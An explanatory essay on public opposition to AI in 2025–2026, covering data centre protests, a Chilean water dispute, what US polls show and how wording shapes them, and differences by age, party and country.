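# Public opposition to AI and whether hostility to it is a legitimate political stance

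## What opposition to AI is, and what "legitimate" can mean

Opposition to AI is any effort to stop, slow or limit the building or use of artificial intelligence systems, whatever the feeling behind it. It includes a town council voting down a data centre (a building full of the computers that AI runs on) and a group campaigning for a ban on machines more capable than people. By late 2026 such efforts were under way in many countries. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) lists street protests in India, Britain and France, pauses on data centre building in San Francisco, New York state and Thailand, and college students who booed mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies. People now also dispute whether this opposition is "legitimate", and they often mean different things by the word.

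### Concern, opposition, refusal and hostility

Concern about AI is worry, and it need not lead to anything. An office worker who drafts emails with a chatbot and worries about where the text ends up is concerned about AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), which reports a survey of 2,055 British adults, found that many people both see benefits and worry about the downsides, rather than dividing cleanly into "pro" and "anti" camps.

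Opposition starts when someone tries to change what other people build or do. A resident who speaks against a data centre at a planning meeting opposes AI in this sense, even if they use it every day at work and feel no hostility towards it.

Refusal means declining to use, supply or accommodate AI as a political or ethical act. An illustrator who turns down a job because the client insists on an image generator is refusing. In the King's College London survey, 42% of people said they deliberately limit their use of AI, but the second most common reason, after privacy and security, was a preference for working the way they already do. That is habit or taste, so counting the whole 42% as refusal would overstate it. Computer scientists also use the word when a chatbot declines to answer a request. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) studies refusals in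 this technical sense, and notes that other scholars use the term for acts of resistance by marginalised communities.

Hostility is a settled negative stance toward AI as a whole. Luccioni photographed an example on a window in Montréal, where somebody had written "FUCK AI" beside a call for "social war on the smart city". Hostility often goes with refusal to use AI, but not always, even among artists. A 2026 study that Luccioni and LaCroix cite found that 99% of the visual artists it polled disliked AI and 85% refused to use it at all, so roughly one in seven disliked it without refusing it entirely.

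Some observers doubt that the recent mood amounts to more than the wariness that greets any new technology. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, leaned towards this view when it published its findings on AI. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman disagrees, citing older Pew surveys. Americans in 1999 were very positive about computers and the internet, and in 2015 a large majority thought that technology companies had a good effect on the country. The comparison is loose, since the 2015 question was about companies and the enthusiasm of 1999 was strongest among people already online, but it still makes novelty a poor explanation by itself.

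### What people oppose

It is hard to tell from the word "AI" what a protester opposes, because its meaning can shift within a single conversation from a computing technique to one model, an app, the infrastructure behind it, or a machine that nobody has built yet. Luccioni and LaCroix call this problem referential indeterminacy.

Some people object to the technology itself. A poet who thinks machines should never imitate human writing would still object if the models were better, the companies treated people better and the electricity were cleaner.

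Others object to one use of AI but not to the rest. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measured attitudes in nine countries to six military uses of AI, from decision support to weapons that kill with no human decision. People who opposed autonomous killing on principle tended to support those weapons less, but their opposition did not predict their views of military AI in general. Outside the military, *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) collected moral judgements of 100 applications and found that acceptance varies predictably from one application to the next, so a single verdict on "AI" would hide most of the variation.

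Some people oppose particular AI companies rather than AI itself. The British think tank IPPR (2026) counts "QuitGPT", whose name plays on OpenAI's ChatGPT, among the movements in a growing anti-AI coalition. A customer who drops ChatGPT because of how OpenAI behaves might still sign up with a rival.

Some opposition to AI is directed at data centres. In June 2026 the governor of Michigan, Gretchen Whitmer, attended the ground-breaking for one with the chief executives of Oracle, OpenAI and the developer, Related Digital. Lim (2026), who lives about 30 km from the site, writes about the resistance in *AI backlash*. At a protest in July a demonstrator carried a sign that read "Water is Life", a slogan that isn't specific to AI and could equally be used against a bottling plant.

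A data centre houses servers, data storage, network equipment and cooling machinery. AI companies use this equipment to train a model, by running huge quantities of text, images or other data through thousands of chips, and again every time somebody uses the finished model. "Hyperscale" data centres have at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet of space, and some cover a million square feet or more (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026, *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*). About half of a data centre's electricity runs the computing equipment, and cooling typically takes another 40%.

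The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, even though the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. More people use AI, and newer applications such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. Wiseman (2026) cites an estimate that the United States has more than 3,000 working data centres, with over 1,500 more in development as of April 2026.

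The remaining target is the attempt to build what researchers call superintelligence, meaning systems that surpass people. PauseAI, a movement founded in Utrecht by the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, wants to temporarily halt training of the most powerful general systems. Stop AI, an American group, wants to ban artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Members of either group can use today's chatbots without contradicting these aims.

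Protests often mix these targets. Vandals at Mila, a research institute in Montréal, left the words "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on its walls, and posters at demonstrations show killer robots, surveillance cameras and statistics on chatbots' water use. Luccioni and LaCroix think this vagueness backfires, because treating AI as one menacing agent reinforces the companies' claims about how powerful their products are and draws attention away from the people who decided to build and sell them. The industry also uses the term vaguely. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has told people who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix point out that the programs most useful for climate work are mostly small predictive ones, very different from the large language models that drive the building boom.

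Their further claim, that protest ends up enriching the companies, fits poorly with the evidence on data centres. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* reports that the investment bank Jefferies told clients setbacks to data centres were "sapping confidence" among investors.

### How opposition grew

Before 2024, most of the opposition came from specialists and artists. In January 2022, the voice actor Troy Baker faced an immediate backlash when he announced a partnership with a company that sold AI voice clones. That August, a picture made with the image generator Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, which angered people online. OpenAI released ChatGPT late that year. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked laboratories in an open letter to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. PauseAI began that May, the same month that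 hundreds of experts and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Stop AI followed in 2024.

The broad backlash dates from 2025. Wilkins's *AI Backlash Grew Massively in 2025* describes discontent in small towns, classrooms, game studios and Senate committees. "Clanker", a *Star Wars* insult for robots, came into wide use that year, including for chatbots.

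In the first quarter of 2026 opponents delayed or blocked at least 75 American data centre projects, according to a Data Center Watch count reported by Platformer; the number of organised groups doubled to 833. In April IPPR warned British ministers of a "techlash". In May graduates booed Gloria Caulfield, a Florida property executive, for calling AI the next industrial revolution. On 14 July New York imposed a one-year moratorium on data centre construction, becoming the first US state to enforce one, according to a WIRED post carried by Drudge Retort (2026). By the November midterm elections data centres were a campaign issue for both parties.

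### Three senses of "legitimate"

People who call this opposition legitimate, or deny that it is, may be making any of three judgements.

People who call opposition to AI legitimate may mean that it is permissible, so that people may hold the view and act on it within the law. In a democracy, this ordinarily covers speaking, marching, voting, boycotting and suing. The quality of the opinion hardly matters, since someone whose fear of AI comes from a film about killer robots has the same vote as an engineer.

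People who call opposition to AI legitimate may mean that it is reasonable, or supported by good reasons. In this sense, a stance is not legitimate if the evidence and arguments for it are too weak. Luccioni and LaCroix use the word this way when they contrast "legitimate critique" of exploitation by technology companies with fears of extinction, which they consider inflated. A reader who takes the extinction risk seriously will apply the same test but reach a different conclusion.

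Or they may mean that institutions owe it an answer, such as a hearing from a planning board, reasons from a court or consideration by a legislature. Whether institutions owe one depends more on how a decision affects people and what part they had in it than on how well they argue. Devlin (2026) writes in *Down with AI doom* that people are increasingly frustrated at having no say in how technology develops. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* lists a lack of disclosure and public involvement among the public's concerns about AI data centres, along with energy and water. A developer could solve the water problem without addressing the complaint about involvement. How much private companies owe is harder to settle than how much public bodies owe. Devlin, who co-wrote the King's College London study, argues that people need a real ability to opt out of AI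 where it matters, which would place duties on employers and technology firms as well as the state.

A stance can pass one of these tests and fail another. Activists in Amsterdam threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction. They may have had excellent reasons to oppose it, but the attack was still illegal. Someone who avoids AI pictures because they find them ugly breaks no law and needs no better reason, but governments don't have to respond to that dislike.

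A dispute over water in Chile shows how the second and third tests differ. In early 2020, Google received initial approval for a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago with about 88,000 residents. Residents and local officials objected that it could harm the capital's parched aquifer (Reuters, *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks*, 2024). The journalist Karen Hao later wrote in *Empire of AI* that the data centre could require more than a thousand times as much water as the entire population, according to WIRED (2025).

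That figure was wrong. Hao (2025) traced the error to a government document that labelled cubic metres of water as litres, and so understated the residents' consumption by a factor of 1,000. According to Google's environmental report, the data centre could use 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. The people of Cerrillos used about 5.10 billion litres in 2019, so the data centre could have used slightly more water than the whole district, a ratio of 1.045. Andy Masley, who spotted the mistake, puts the ratio at about 0.22 in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*. Hao's ratio uses the maximum Google's permit allowed, and critics have proposed discounting it to allow for lower use in practice.

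Suppose a resident had read the book and repeated the thousandfold figure at a public hearing. The resident would have broken no law. The figure is worthless as a reason to oppose the project, but trusting a published book is a forgivable mistake, and the corrected number might justify some of the same worry. The resident would still live above the aquifer, and the authorities would still have a duty to listen despite the mix-up over units.

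The actual objectors could not have taken the number from the book, because they went to court years before it appeared. According to the judgment of Chile's Second Environmental Court (Segundo Tribunal Ambiental, 2024), in October 2020 the environmental authority rejected a request to annul the permit, and that December fourteen residents and the municipality filed claims. In 2022 Google proposed to cool the servers with air, which would end the use of groundwater, and the municipality and all but one of the residents withdrew. In February 2024 the court partly upheld the remaining claim and ordered a new assessment that took climate change into account, according to the litigation database Climate Case Chart. The judges found that the original study had not adequately ruled out significant effects on water. Google then gave up the design approved in 2020, according to the local outlet La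 Batalla.

A duty to answer objectors does not guarantee that they will win. Residents on the northern edge of Santiago challenged the permit for an Amazon data centre because it took no account of a high-voltage line that they said the site would need. They lost, and the project went ahead, as Reuters reported in *Amazon's Chile Data Center Moves Ahead After Residents Lose Environmental Challenge* (2026). The ruling rejected their challenge to the permit, but they are still free to oppose the data centre. Whether they have good reasons to do so is a broader question than the one they put to the court.

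## What the surveys show and how wording changes the result

In 2026, five polling organisations each asked a random sample of Americans a general question about AI, and in every survey more people answered negatively than positively. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared the results and found that the size of the gap depends on the question. Negative answers outnumber positive ones by more than five to one in one survey and by only about four to three in another.

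Such agreement is recent. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed research mainly from North America and Europe and found mixed evidence on whether people were more positive or negative about AI. They warned that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they sample and when they ask.

### How a probability sample works

A probability sample is one that pollsters draw at random from a list covering nearly everyone in the population, such as home addresses or possible phone numbers, so nobody can get into it by volunteering. For one of the five surveys, interviewers called randomly generated landline and mobile numbers. For the other four, pollsters questioned members of online panels, which they had built by inviting people at random, mostly by post.

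Random selection lets a pollster calculate how far the result is likely to differ from the true figure by chance. For a simple random sample of n people and an answer near 50%, the margin of error in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of n. With 1,320 people, the margin is 2.7 points. About 19 samples in 20 will give a result within that margin of the true figure.

The people who agree to answer still differ from those who don't, so pollsters weight the results. The Associated Press and its research partner NORC weight by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education, and vote in the 2024 presidential election, according to AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026). If graduates made up 40% of a sample but 35% of adults, each graduate's answer would get a weight of 0.875. Weighting makes the results somewhat less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial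 Intelligence* (2026) gives a margin of error of 3.48 percentage points for its 1,320 respondents, because after weighting their answers provide about as much information as answers from 790 people in a simple random sample.

Anyone can join an opt-in panel. Weighting can give the panel the right share of graduates or pensioners, but it can't correct for differences that the pollster never measured, such as a taste for new gadgets or a habit of clicking through questions without reading them. In an extreme case cited by Roser, a fifth of young American adults in an opt-in poll agreed with the claim that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put it to its random panel.

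Many well-known AI polls use opt-in panels. YouGov (2026) says it draws respondents for its Economist polls from its own opt-in panel, and CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults with YouGov in May. The results of such polls can still be close to those of random samples. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll in which 71% thought AI was developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll a few months later, 64% did. A reader with only the opt-in poll could not tell how close its result was to that of a random sample.

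### Five surveys and their questions

Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest answers. Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports the results. Annenberg asks what impact AI will have on the United States over the next ten years.

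The other two pollsters offer no middle answer. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports whether people expect AI to do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. Ipsos, polling for ABC News and The Washington Post, asked whether AI is a good or a bad thing for society, as reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

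| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (McClain and Park) | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned | 37% equally both | 9% more excited |
| Bentley and Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 39% more harm | 52% equal | 9% more good |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | 39% negative | 35% equal | 18% positive |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% more harm | not offered | 34% more good |
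| Ipsos (ABC News) | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 57% bad | not offered | 42% good |

The middle answer accounts for much of the difference. In Gallup's survey, 9% of people said that AI does more good than harm, while 42% told Ipsos that it is good for society. If both pollsters measured the same underlying opinion, removing the middle option added 33 points to the positive side and 18 to the negative, so people in the middle would lean towards AI by almost two to one. This estimate is rough because the surveys were five months apart and worded differently, but it is still a good reason not to count everyone outside Gallup's 9% as an opponent.

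Surveys in 2025 also seemed to conflict. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports that Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split, with 42% saying that AI's benefits outweigh its costs and 41% saying the reverse. Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned. Ipsos asked people to weigh benefits against costs, while Pew asked how they felt. Someone can expect large benefits from AI and still worry about it.

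None of the five questions measures hostility directly. A person who is "more concerned than excited" may use a chatbot regularly and want no regulation beyond a privacy law. The most negative answers on a scale are a closer measure. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely" bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

A single overall verdict on AI also hides large differences between subjects. In two survey rounds in 2026, Annenberg asked what effect AI would have on thirteen areas of life. Medical research was the only one where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57% to 16%. Opinion on government services was fairly close, at 24% positive and 31% negative. On personal privacy and data security, 6% expected a positive effect and 69% a negative one. Quinnipiac found people divided over health care, where 45% expected more harm and 43% more good, while in education 64% expected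 more harm and 27% more good.

### What people mean when they fear extinction

Survey results on human extinction vary even more. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. The next month Ipsos asked people to rate several possible consequences of AI's growth, and 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction.

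These results are compatible. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people felt about a mildly worded possibility, a system that *could potentially threaten* survival. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% can sensibly be very concerned, since the loss would be total, but would have no reason to tell Ipsos that the risk is high. The 73% also includes people who were only somewhat concerned, and the 38% who were very concerned are much closer to the Ipsos figure.

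Other pollsters have worded the question differently. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming AI, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned that one would end the human race. A campaigner can quote the 73% to show that fear of extinction is normal, and an opponent can quote the 27% to show that it is a minority view. Both numbers are accurate, but the 73% is poor evidence that most Americans expect a disaster.

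It also matters that Ipsos asked about extinction as part of a list of risks. Of the fears ABC News reports from that list, extinction was the least common. Some 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack into secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54% that economic inequality would grow.

### Bad for society, less bad for me

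In the same Ipsos survey, 57% called AI bad for society, while 49% called it bad for them personally and 50% called it good for them. The gap was much smaller for the most negative answer, with 17% calling AI extremely bad for society and 15% calling it extremely bad for them.

The gap between what people expect for others and for themselves is widest on work. Quinnipiac found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor of business analytics, said people seem readier to predict a tougher market than to expect to lose out themselves. That may be wishful thinking, but the two beliefs are compatible. If AI eliminated one job in ten, the 70% would be right that opportunities had shrunk, and nine workers in ten would still keep their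 jobs.

The result also depends on which group the percentage is based on. In Annenberg's spring survey, 29% of adults were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Another 30% weren't working, so about two-fifths of those with jobs were worried.

The gap between how people view AI's effect on society and its effect on themselves doesn't appear in every survey. Quinnipiac's general question was about people's own day-to-day lives, and 55% expected more harm than good, a more negative result than Ipsos got when it asked whether AI was good or bad for people personally. The surveys differ in month, method and the choice between "harm" and "bad", and nobody has asked the same people both questions in a way that would separate these causes.

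A nurse can find a chatbot useful for drafting notes and still think that AI is filling the internet with false stories, as about half of Annenberg's respondents expect it to do. Opposing something because it harms other people is ordinary in politics and can be reasonable. Some critics of the backlash might take the gap as a sign that people have absorbed their dislike of AI from the news, and they may be right in some cases. But they would still have to show that the expected harm to others is unlikely, which a survey can't settle.

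### The jump in 2023

Pew has asked its question every year since 2021, which makes it the longest of these series.

| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people, and the overall level has barely changed since. Concern has kept rising among adults under 30 but has fallen back among people aged 50 to 64.

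Pew changed its wording early in the series. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition, with recognising speech or pictures as examples. It later asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". Roser dates the older wording to 2021, and concern rose by only one point the following year, so the change probably didn't cause the later jump. But it makes the comparison with 2021 a little less secure than the comparison with 2023.

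A Swiss study supports the idea that opinion turned at about this time. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. They asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, such as setting an insurance premium, choosing whom to interview for a job or releasing a prisoner. Averaged over the seven, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. The share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%.

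The company that ran the Swiss survey filled quotas for age, gender and language region and then weighted the answers, so this was not strictly a probability sample. The researchers screened out careless respondents by telling everyone to tick both "red" and "green", whatever their favourite colours were, and excluding the 363 who failed. They also told respondents to think of AI as it exists and not the superhuman machines of films, so fear of such machines is unlikely to explain the change. The study can't establish that ChatGPT caused the change, because the whole country lived through the same events and there was no comparison group.

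Other American surveys show more change over time than Pew's. In the Bentley-Gallup surveys, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac recorded a larger increase, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same months, the share with no opinion fell by seven points and the share expecting more good fell by four, so much of the increase may have come from people who previously had no opinion.

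The trend in these figures depends on the starting date. Opinion has turned sharply against AI since 2025, but Gallup's longer record shows that it has returned to its 2023 level. Quinnipiac's comparison doesn't go back far enough to show whether the same happened in its polling.

The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs has risen in all three survey series, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026 in Pew's, from 73% to 79% in one year in Gallup's, and from 56% to 70% in under a year in Quinnipiac's. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share of workers concerned about their own jobs also rose, from 21% to 30%.

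### Slow it, pause it or stop it

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), reporting a September poll, sums up their view as wanting to slow development but not stop it. In the AP-NORC poll, conducted the same month, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

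Pollsters get bigger majorities for slow AI development when the question links slowness with a benefit and speed with a drawback. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, and 23% wanted speed even if it led to mistakes. The Fox News poll in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) gave a stronger reason for speed, staying ahead of countries like China, and 2 in 10 voters chose it against 8 in 10 for a careful approach. Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and only 9% chose the faster option.

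Support for a halt depends on its conditions. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that called for a pause in 2023, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. That condition helps explain the apparent conflict with the CBS result. A respondent who expects proof within a year is agreeing to a short delay, while one who thinks proof is impossible is agreeing to a permanent ban. The total includes both and doesn't show how many there are of each.

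Most people also want governments to act. Annenberg found in summer 2026 that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that a smaller majority, 59%, favored strict regulation, while 25% preferred minimal rules to promote innovation.

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 8 in 10 adults want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. According to Ortutay and Sanders, about half considered promoting innovation extremely or very important, and slightly fewer thought the same about competing with China. Most people who want restraint, then, are asking for a slower and more closely supervised industry, which is evidence of opposition to AI but only weak evidence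 of hostility.

### Whether the backlash is overstated

The journalist Eric Levitz made the best-known argument that the polls do not show hatred of AI, in Vox's *The political backlash to AI is overstated* (2025), which also circulated as *What the public really thinks about AI*. He was responding to a Politico report, reposted by Low (2025), in which Democratic politicians and strategists urged their party to run against AI without reservations. He was also responding to the commentator Josh Marshall, who wrote in Talking Points Memo's *The Grand AI Disconnect* that "everyone basically hates it" and that the public ranked AI only slightly ahead of child molesters.

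Levitz accepted that Americans were anxious and wanted regulation, but argued that unease and ambivalence described the mood better than hate. A poll by the Democratic data firm Blue Rose Research found 40.1% optimistic about AI and 35.6% pessimistic. In a December survey of 1,000 registered voters by Navigator Research, 49% had a favourable view of AI and 41% an unfavourable one. Gallup found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have the world's most advanced AI, and that 56% wanted the government to spend more on AI research. A party that opposed AI without reservations would be unlikely to satisfy those voters.

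Critics of AI liked to quote a Pew finding that only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. But only 35% expected a negative effect, so Levitz also read the survey as showing that about two-thirds foresaw positive or neutral effects. This goes too far in the other direction, since it counts everybody who didn't choose "negative" as positive or neutral. When Annenberg asked a similar question in 2026, 8% weren't sure, and 35% expected positive and negative effects in equal measure. People in the second group may foresee both great benefits and great damage, which is different from expecting little effect either way.

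Later polls cast doubt on the claim that Americans view AI favourably. Fortune (2026) reports that opinion of AI had "fallen off a cliff" in an NBC News poll in March, though the Democratic Party was less popular. According to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), voters in that poll liked AI less than Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations. *Only things less popular than AI are Iran, Democrats*, a commentary reposted on a web forum, gives AI's net rating as minus 20. In the May poll reported by Tech Newsday, 51% were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25% were optimistic, whereas Levitz cited a narrow lead for optimists.

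Navigator's net rating in December was plus 8. A fall of 28 points in three months would be unusually large, given that Pew's figure moved by two points in a year, and differences in sampling and wording probably explain part of the apparent fall. Even so, none of the five random-sample surveys from 2026, including the two that offered no middle answer, found the favourable balance that Levitz relied on.

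Levitz's point about salience, or how much an issue matters to voters compared with others, has held up better. When AP-NORC asked people in December 2025 to name five problems for the government to work on, 3% named one involving technology, AI or social media. In Navigator's survey, 7% placed AI among their top five issues. Alec Tyson, an Ipsos pollster, told The Verge during the 2026 campaign that AI and data centres were not among the top concerns people raised, "at least not yet". In The Argument's poll, which closed in early June, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

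The last figure may conceal some growth, because it is harder for an issue to make the top two than the top five. Jain found that a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity but left it out of their top two issues. Since 27% in total thought extinction likely, only about 2% of voters both thought so and put AI in their top two. Most of the 6% who ranked AI that high must therefore have had other reasons. The rankings may also understate how much AI matters to voters, because someone whose main worry is losing work to AI may answer "jobs" or "the economy" when asked about priorities.

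If average concern is about where it was in 2023, the backlash of 2026 must consist of something else, and some of that is stronger feeling. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who say AI makes them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Anger is closer to hostility than concern is, and angry people may be more likely to turn up at a meeting. But not every measure of strong feeling has risen. The share who told Annenberg that AI's impact on the country would be "very negative" was 22% in the spring and 21% in the summer.

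Annenberg's two rounds are unusually good evidence on short-term change because 1,241 people answered both. As a group, their expectations of AI's impact on the country did not shift significantly, but individuals were only moderately consistent. The correlation between a person's answers in the two rounds was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. This suggests that a fair number of people haven't yet settled on a general view of AI. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres near their homes rose from 49% to 61% of all respondents.

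The rest of the change comes from people organising. Local groups fighting data centres had multiplied by the spring, and by September PBS was reporting angry public meetings from Minnesota to New Jersey. These campaigns don't need a shift in national opinion, because a few hundred residents who already disliked a project can fill a council chamber. Most of them would have given Pew the same answer in 2023 as they would now.

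## Who is hostile to AI and why

Overall concern about AI in the United States has been steady since 2023, but it has shifted between age groups and political parties. Researchers have tested several explanations for why people turn against AI, though most of their evidence is correlational.

### Age and the fear for jobs

In 2021, 31% of Americans under 30 told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. McClain and Park report that by June 2026 this had risen to 55%, the first majority in that age group, while the share who were more excited than concerned had fallen from 25% to 11%. These figures don't measure how many individuals changed their minds, because about two in five of the under-30s of 2021 had turned 30 by 2026 and been replaced by people who were 13 to 17 in 2021.

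Whether the young are the most hostile age group depends on the question asked. People aged 65 and over are slightly more likely than younger adults to feel more concerned than excited about AI. But *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, against 35% of the oldest group. Older people can feel uneasy about AI without having decided what it will do, and 21% of the oldest group weren't sure of its effect, compared with 8% of the youngest.

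The table combines Pew's surveys from February and June 2026. The figures in parentheses are changes in percentage points since 2024.

| Age | More concerned than excited | Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | Expect a negative effect on society | Use chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% (+16) | 73% (+12) | 48% | 66% |
| 30–49 | 51% (+4) | 74% (+8) | 39% | 61% |
| 50–64 | 47% (−9) | 72% (+3) | 38% | 42% |
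| 65 and over | 59% (0) | 63% (+5) | 35% | 23% |

Age groups whose expectation of job losses grew more also became more concerned about AI. That fits the idea that fear for jobs is turning young people against AI, but it is a correlation across only four groups, and people who turn against AI for another reason may also start to expect job losses. Expectations about jobs can't explain everything either. People aged 50 to 64 have almost the same expectations as people under 30 but are less negative about AI, perhaps because job losses matter less to someone who will retire in five years.

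Some of this hostility shows up at work. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports that 44% of Gen Z workers, the youngest group, admit to it. Some workers refused to use the tools their employer had chosen, and some deliberately produced poor work to make AI look ineffective. But the definition of sabotage also includes putting company information into unapproved public AI tools, which hardly suggests dislike of AI. Of the workers who admitted to sabotage, 30% said their main motive was fear of losing their job to AI.

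Fortune suggests that smaller pay rises may explain resistance to AI. It cites a paper from the investment firm Apollo, which compared wage changes across 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 and found that real wage growth slowed in those most exposed to AI. The paper used difference-in-differences, with less exposed occupations serving to estimate how wages would have changed without AI. This method can support a claim about pay, but wage data can't explain why people refuse to use chatbots.

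### Party

In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI (Tech Brew, 2025). Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found that the gap had closed by June 2025. Concern among Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while among Republicans it had fallen nine points since 2023, to 50%.

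A one-point difference between the parties is a tie, so the evidence that Democrats have overtaken Republicans in hostility to AI comes from other questions, asked in 2026. In April, Fox News found unfavourable views of AI among 64% of independents, 61% of Democrats and 60% of women without a college degree, and listed all three among the groups driving pessimism. The Axios Harris poll of company reputations asked whether people's opinions of AI had become more positive over the past year. According to The Washington Times (2026), 44% of Republicans said yes, against 35% of Democrats. The parties held similar views of AI companies in 2024, but Democrats have since turned sharply against them.

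This reversal counts against an older explanation, that a conservative temperament makes people wary of AI. If it did, Republicans should have stayed the warier party. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, ran five survey experiments and found that conservatives trusted AI less because they saw it as riskier. But the experiments could not randomly assign people to be conservative, so the link between conservatism and aversion was only a correlation.

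A more likely explanation is that many people base their view of AI on who is in power. The Washington Times connects the shift to the Trump administration, which has promoted AI and loosened federal oversight. Opinion on regulation follows the same pattern. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Anderson and Bishop. More Democrats (54%) than Republicans (a third) trusted the European Union to do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that Democrats were still more doubtful than Republicans about the US government in February 2026.

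The timing is consistent with partisan cues, but more than the party in power changed between 2023 and 2025. A better test will come when a Democrat next becomes president. If partisan cues are the main cause, Republican concern should rise again even without any change in the technology.

### Country

Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*).

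The World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed the answers of 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories, from Bangladesh and Nigeria to Sweden and the United States. Of the 33,803 who gave a verdict, 57% chose "good". Another 4,730 had never heard of AI. A survey can find little hostility in a place because few people there know about AI.

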